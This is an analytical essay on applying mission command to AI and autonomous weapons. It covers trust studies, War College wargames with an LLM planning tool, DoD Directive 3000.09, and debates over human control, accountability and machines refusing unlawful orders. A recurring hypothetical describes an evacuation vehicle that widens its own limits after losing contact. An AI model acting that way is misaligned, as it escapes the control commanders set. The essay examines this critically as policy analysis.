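In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020) wants the principles to guide the people who use such weapons, and he mostly avoids asking whether a machine can satisfy them. Michael, a US Air Force major, built scenarios around how strictly American and international policy might restrain autonomous weapons. In some, the weapon has a "short tether" and works alongside a person, while in others it has a long tether and little supervision. Commanders decide how much risk to accept and, on that basis, use their intent and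 orders to set how much initiative the weapon gets. Weapons with less supervision need more testing before anyone should trust them.

He also expects that if machines replace soldiers at the front, commanders will have fewer of their own people to lose and will worry more about escalation, civilian deaths and mission failure. Risk to troops is one reason commanders are cautious, so they might use the machines more freely.

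This is sensible advice for a commander, and it doesn't depend on machines having trust or understanding. But it works best for weapons on a short tether, where a person can interpret the order as the situation changes. Michael says weapons on a long tether would need programming with mission-type orders, commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, plus the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. Bunker doubted that machines could have these abilities. Michael would rather see a person acknowledge an order, in words or body language, than get "a blinking green light" from a machine.

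### Trust between soldiers and machines

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) expect autonomous systems to become team members in a functional sense, as units come to depend on them as much as on soldiers. Their paper, *From Tools to Teammates*, draws on interviews with 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. Whether machines become team members will depend on what soldiers are willing to hand over to them. Soldiers trust one another partly for integrity and loyalty. A machine can't return loyalty, so people judge it on whether it is reliable, predictable and useful, and they forgive its mistakes less easily than human ones.

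On a British Army exercise that Neads and colleagues describe, limited bandwidth caused a new digital system to show out-of-date positions for some friendly units. This led the staff to check every position by radio and eventually to abandon the whole system for paper maps. The system only displayed information and made no decisions, so the parallel with an autonomous vehicle is loose.

Predictability may be the hardest of the three qualities to achieve in newer machines. A machine-learning system can behave differently when given the same inputs, as Neads and colleagues point out, and its operators may not be able to follow its reasoning. One officer asked them, "How do we trust when we don't understand the AI algorithms?" A commander can't build much functional confidence in such a machine from one success. That would take many trials, including some where the machine should refuse or turn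 back.

People can also trust machines too much. When a reliable system recommends actions, people's error rate tends to follow the machine's, which suggests they have started to defer to it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a logistics vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in the scoring rule its designers used to train it. The soldiers treat it like a military working dog that has picked a favourite. Soldiers who believe a vehicle is loyal might expect it to behave loyally under fire.

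Experience seems to change attitudes, though the evidence is weak. Michael cites a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops saw drones "as riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft", but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Working with drones may have changed the troops' minds, or the drones may have performed better in the units that used them most. These drones had remote human pilots, so some of the distrust was not about autonomy.

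Paul Lushenko of the Army War College and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed US military cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They distinguished between "centaur" teams, in which people direct machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which machines direct people. Hepworth and colleagues report that the cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed the implications of such attitudes in a 2024 podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko said that training could bring cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare too. Henschke warned that trust can be misplaced, so even a large rise in trust wouldn't show that the machines were trustworthy.

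Mission command for machines is a centaur arrangement, so the cadets' preference suggests that future officers would accept it more readily than the alternative. But the cadets were answering questions about hypothetical deployments, and none of them had given a machine an order and observed the result.

Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a related experiment in which Lushenko measured serving officers' willingness to work with AI-enhanced military technology in a hypothetical war. He varied nine attributes of the technology, including its use, results and oversight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used the same kind of design to study trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust depended on a mixture of technical, operational and oversight features. Results like these can help designers learn what officers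 want from a system, but they do not measure how well a system would follow intent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. In the study, 236 West Point cadets and a comparable sample of the public did a target identification task, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to accept mistaken advice from it. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their coursework, so the comparison can't confirm Defense One's suggestion that efforts such as West Point's 2024–25 academic theme of people and machines worked.

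The experiment also tested an algorithm that only gave advice. The cadets could reject that advice before anything happened, whereas nobody could overrule an evacuation vehicle that misjudged a detour in a dead zone.

### Experiments with AI in planning staffs

The Army War College has tried AI in exercises, again as an adviser. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame held on 18 July 2025 during a course for theatre army staff. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, and the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game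 because of the delay.

In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, student strategists drafted US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan didn't bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot do abductive reasoning, by which they mean making inferences about a problem with no precedent. One exercise with a model now several generations old is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The students also missed Taiwan, and the lead facilitator, who noticed the omission, had watched earlier classes make it.

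Lushenko and colleagues discuss another War College exercise, which divided a class into three groups. One planned without AI, one used it to check for things they had missed, and one used it from the start to write a policy. Lushenko concluded from the students' feedback that people need enough expertise to recognise when the AI is wrong. He gave no scores for the groups, so the exercise doesn't show which planned best. Wilcox and Metcalf also acknowledge the limits of their own evidence, which they call "anecdotal and experiential".

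They nevertheless argue that mission command cannot be automated, partly because good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops. They also ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative replaces the higher commander's goals. The evacuation vehicle poses this risk, but their exercises couldn't test it because Donovan only made suggestions and people decided what to do with them. A field test would have to give a machine a purpose as well as a task, cut its communications link, and then change the situation so that the task no longer served the purpose. Bunker's recommendations in 2020 included simulations, exercises and wargames with mixed units of people and autonomous machines, which would be a cheaper place to start.

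## Human control, responsibility and the US directive on autonomous weapons

The AI tools in these exercises only gave advice. A US commander who gave a machine both a weapon and a purpose would have to follow Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the department can revise it or waive parts of it.

### What the directive requires

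The directive's central rule is that every weapon it covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

Much of how the directive treats a weapon depends on whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not.

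By this test, a machine that carries out a mission-type order to use force will usually be an autonomous weapon. Suppose the brigade withdrawing across the river uses armed drones, instead of a company, to keep enemy armour from crossing. Nobody has picked out particular tanks, so drones that did this without further help would be choosing their own targets. The casualty evacuation vehicle carries no weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

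Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The drones at the river would not be exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

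The Department of Defense also requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and further testing after software changes. Senior officials approve a weapon for certain missions, environments and targets, and a substantial change to any of these can require a new review. These limits fit poorly with mission command, which armies value for situations they did not foresee. A drone that accepted any order in plain English could be given a mission outside its approval, and someone would have to notice that the mission was not approved.

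### When a weapon loses contact

The directive's clause closest to mission command requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had the same rule but mentioned only the timeframe.

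A weapon that has lost its link can't receive operator input, so it has to stop if it can't stay within its limits. The US Army expects a human subordinate in that position to use disciplined initiative. Suppose the drones' assigned area covers the bridge but not the spot upstream where the enemy is laying its pontoon. A human company should attack the pontoon, but drones whose link is jammed should leave it alone, even though the commander would want it destroyed.

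The conflict is narrow because the clause covers only engagements. The drones could still watch the pontoon, or fly back to where the radio works and report it. Losing the link also does not oblige them to stop if they are within their limits. If tanks drove onto the bridge, drones with the right approval could attack without calling anyone. The commander could also widen the limits beforehand, such as by adding the upstream bank to the drones' area in case the radio fails.

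But the drones couldn't widen the limits themselves just because they inferred that the commander would approve. The evacuation vehicle widened its own limits in roughly this way when it took its detour. An armed vehicle designed to widen its limits on firing in the same way would probably fail the senior review.

The 2012 version also explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could engage only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement. The practical effect may be small, since a weapon that started choosing its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. However, engineers now have to infer the rule for jamming from the directive's definitions.

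### The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over definitions

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, described the 2023 revision as the policy's first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision did not radically change the directive and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons.

A third version of the directive is due. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, but the update is also meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Searches up to early December found no public report that the department had issued the update. The 2023 version may therefore still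 be in force, although a new one could have been issued without attracting attention.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could weaken testing and human judgement. His main worry was that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict US bases or flights. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, reported that Pentagon insiders were hurrying to meet the 90-day deadline.

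Congress may settle some of this by law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill would specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or terminate, include a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. If the bill requires that operators be able to intervene at every moment, it would rule out most of what mission command for armed machines is supposed to achieve, because operators can't reach a jammed drone. The bill would change much less if operators only have to be able to intervene while there is a link.

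The scope of the directive is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can operate with full autonomy. Only doctrine and policy keep an operator in the decision. Tan wants the definitions updated rather than replaced.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can find and attack tanks by itself, but comes with instructions to wait for an operator's choice, arguably fits both definitions. If the department treats it as semi-autonomous, it avoids senior review. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without specific approval, but a unit losing its drones to jamming would have a strong incentive to change the setting. A definition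 based only on capability would close this gap, but it would also require senior review of many weapons that their users never meant to use autonomously.

### Meaningful human control

Outside the United States, much of the debate has been about a different phrase. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013, out of concern that weapons might soon hunt for targets over wide areas and long periods with no human supervisor. There is still no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund to list four elements that most definitions share:

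- Informed operators. People have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon and where they are using it.
- Ability to intervene. An operator can change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and has enough time to understand what is happening first.
- Tested reliability. The weapon behaves predictably, and extensive testing has shown this.
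- Accountability. Somebody answers for the weapon at every stage from design to retirement.

The US directive includes much of this but never uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The 2012 version came out before the phrase caught on, and the department kept "judgment" in 2023 when it could have switched. A 2018 US working paper for UN talks explained the preference. It argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has control but exercises little judgment, while a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then needs no further input. The distinction is reasonable, but it also suits a country that wants to keep its options open, because it is much harder to check whether someone exercised judgment an hour before an attack than whether an off switch works.

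According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They see this as part of a shift in the debate that supports their proposal to replace control with command. But the new phrase still contains "control". It reads more like a compromise that combines "judgement", the American term, with the term many other states preferred, and it does not specify how much of each a given context requires.

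### Meaningful human command

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in a 2023 paper on how people could stay responsible for weapons that act too fast, or over too long a period, for anyone to supervise. Devitt based the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would write an advance *control* directive, which authorises an autonomous system to take certain well-defined actions in a range of situations.

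One advantage is that this leaves a signed document to inspect afterwards. It also fits Directive 3000.09 fairly well, because the commander sets any wider limits before contact is lost and the machine doesn't have to infer them. The medical comparison is less reassuring, because patients mostly authorise things that will happen to their own bodies, while a commander authorises harm to other people. Advance care directives also often fail to cover the situation that arises. A relative or doctor then has to interpret them, whereas a weapon without communications would have to interpret the commander's instructions itself.

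Hepworth and colleagues use the same term for something looser. In their version, the commander delegates part of a mission to a machine much as they would to a junior officer, and the machine works out the details within the commander's intent. It could even divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. They object to meaningful human control on three grounds:

- Supervision depends on radio links, which give the enemy something to attack.
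- Waiting for a person wastes the speed that makes AI useful.
- Armies already assign responsibility through command, so a standard based on direct control doesn't match how they work.

The table compares the four elements of meaningful human control with what the directive and Hepworth and colleagues would require.

| Element | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Informed operators | Trained operators and an interface they can readily understand | Commanders who have trained with the machine and know its limits |
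| Ability to intervene | Clear procedures to deactivate functions, and a way to disengage AI that behaves in unintended ways | Limits set beforehand, with reports and new guidance when there is a link |
| Tested reliability | Realistic testing, with more after changes | Certification that the machine can do this kind of mission |
| Accountability | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use care and follow the law | The commander and the unit's existing controls |

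Three of the rows are nearly identical. The real disagreement is over the ability to intervene, and Hepworth and colleagues slightly exaggerate that disagreement. They describe meaningful human control as a micro-management approach, yet concede elsewhere that it doesn't require steering the machine by remote control. Someone who supports meaningful human control could accept a drone that acts alone for ten minutes within a small area, but would object to one that acts alone for a day and determines how far its own limits extend.

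Hepworth and colleagues say their concept covers autonomous weapons and all other military AI, but they illustrate it with an ambulance. An armed example would help. A bad decision by the ambulance can kill the soldier inside it, but the ambulance doesn't have to decide whether a group of people are combatants, whether they are trying to surrender, or how many civilian deaths an attack could justify.

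### Who answers, and who refuses

Delegation in an army normally comes with two safeguards. A lieutenant who shoots prisoners can go to prison, whatever the captain intended, and a lieutenant who is ordered to shoot them has a legal duty to refuse, because the order is manifestly unlawful. Nobody can punish a drone, and it won't refuse an order unless somebody has built it to, so a commander who delegates to a machine loses both safeguards. This is the most serious objection to meaningful human command, and it applies to both Devitt's version and that of Hepworth and colleagues.

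One reply is to give the commander more responsibility. In a 2021 article, *Command Responsibility*, Miller uses the legal doctrine of that name as a model for defining meaningful human control. Under the doctrine, commanders are guilty if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known that those subordinates were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Much of this applies to machines. A commander should know from the test results what a drone is likely to get wrong, and should ground it after a bad strike until somebody finds the cause.

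The doctrine of command responsibility works less well as a way of assigning guilt for what a machine does. It makes commanders answer for crimes that their subordinates commit, and a machine can't commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example by launching a weapon they knew could not tell soldiers from civilians. If the weapon had passed its tests and then failed in a way nobody could have predicted, there might be no guilty person. That can happen with ordinary weapons too, such as a missile with a faulty fin, but a machine that interprets its orders can behave unexpectedly in many more ways.

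Effective control also means something different when the subordinate is a machine. A captain still has an important kind of control over a platoon that is out of radio contact, because the soldiers know they will have to account for their actions when they return. A drone is not influenced by the prospect of a court martial, so its commander's control depends on what the designers built in, what the order specified and whether the link works. Losing the link therefore removes more control over a drone than over a platoon. This makes Miller's model more useful as a test before launch, when the commander can still decide not to send the machine, than as a reason to worry less about what happens afterwards.

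Hepworth and colleagues want to hold the team accountable. They argue that there is no real accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine, and they would rely on the existing controls and norms for holding a military unit to account. Somebody does always decide to deploy the machine, but a list of everyone involved does not show who was at fault. Suppose the detour had killed the casualty. The commander set a limit without giving the reason for it, the designers let the vehicle relax its limits when it lost contact, and the people who certified it may never have tested it in a dead zone. Each could reasonably blame the others. Hepworth and colleagues also write that the commander keeps ultimate authority, which suggests a simpler answer, but they don't explain how the commander's share of accountability relates to the unit's.

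Current US policy leans towards holding human commanders responsible. The White House memorandum states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable" for keeping the use of AI consistent with civil liberties and the law. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which seems to exclude machines. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. This makes it clearer who is accountable, but it also means the military will mostly be judging itself.

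Directive 3000.09 does not deal with the refusal of unlawful orders. It requires a weapon to stop if it can't act consistently with its commander's intentions, but this doesn't prevent an unlawful attack that the commander intends. The directive leaves it to the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to follow the law of war. In an ordinary unit, a criminal order has to pass through soldiers, any of whom might refuse, whereas an order to a fleet of drones might pass through one operator or none.

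In a 2021 article on the duty to take precautions in attack, the legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard consider whether robots should be able to refuse orders. They compare such a robot to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which takes over to correct a pilot's mistake. The comparison works for errors that a machine can detect reliably. If an officer enters the coordinates of a hospital on a protected list, a drone could decline to attack and ask someone more senior for confirmation. It would do so regardless of how tired, angry or frightened the people around it were.

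But aviation also shows the danger of letting software override people. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings, and 346 people died in two crashes. A drone that refuses to fire because it has misclassified what its sensors detected could cause the deaths of the soldiers it is protecting, and an enemy who learned which markings trigger a refusal would paint them on its military trucks. Many unlawful orders are also hard to recognise from the air. How many civilian deaths would be too many depends on the target's military value, and the drone may have no information about that value except what the commander provides.

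NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. A function that lets a machine refuse orders would presumably be acceptable if the government had approved it, but might not be if a supplier had added it on its own principles. The institution giving the orders would therefore largely decide which orders its machines could refuse. Such a function could still stop a rogue or tired officer, because lawyers far from the fighting would have written its rules. It would do little against an unlawful policy from the top, which is when armies have most needed people to refuse.

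Building a drone to refuse unlawful orders would partly restore one safeguard but not the other. If the drone failed to refuse such an order, the blame would fall on the people who gave it and perhaps on those who had vouched for the refusal function. To judge whether these people had been reckless, a court would want to know how often the drone had refused unlawful orders in testing and how often it had refused lawful ones.
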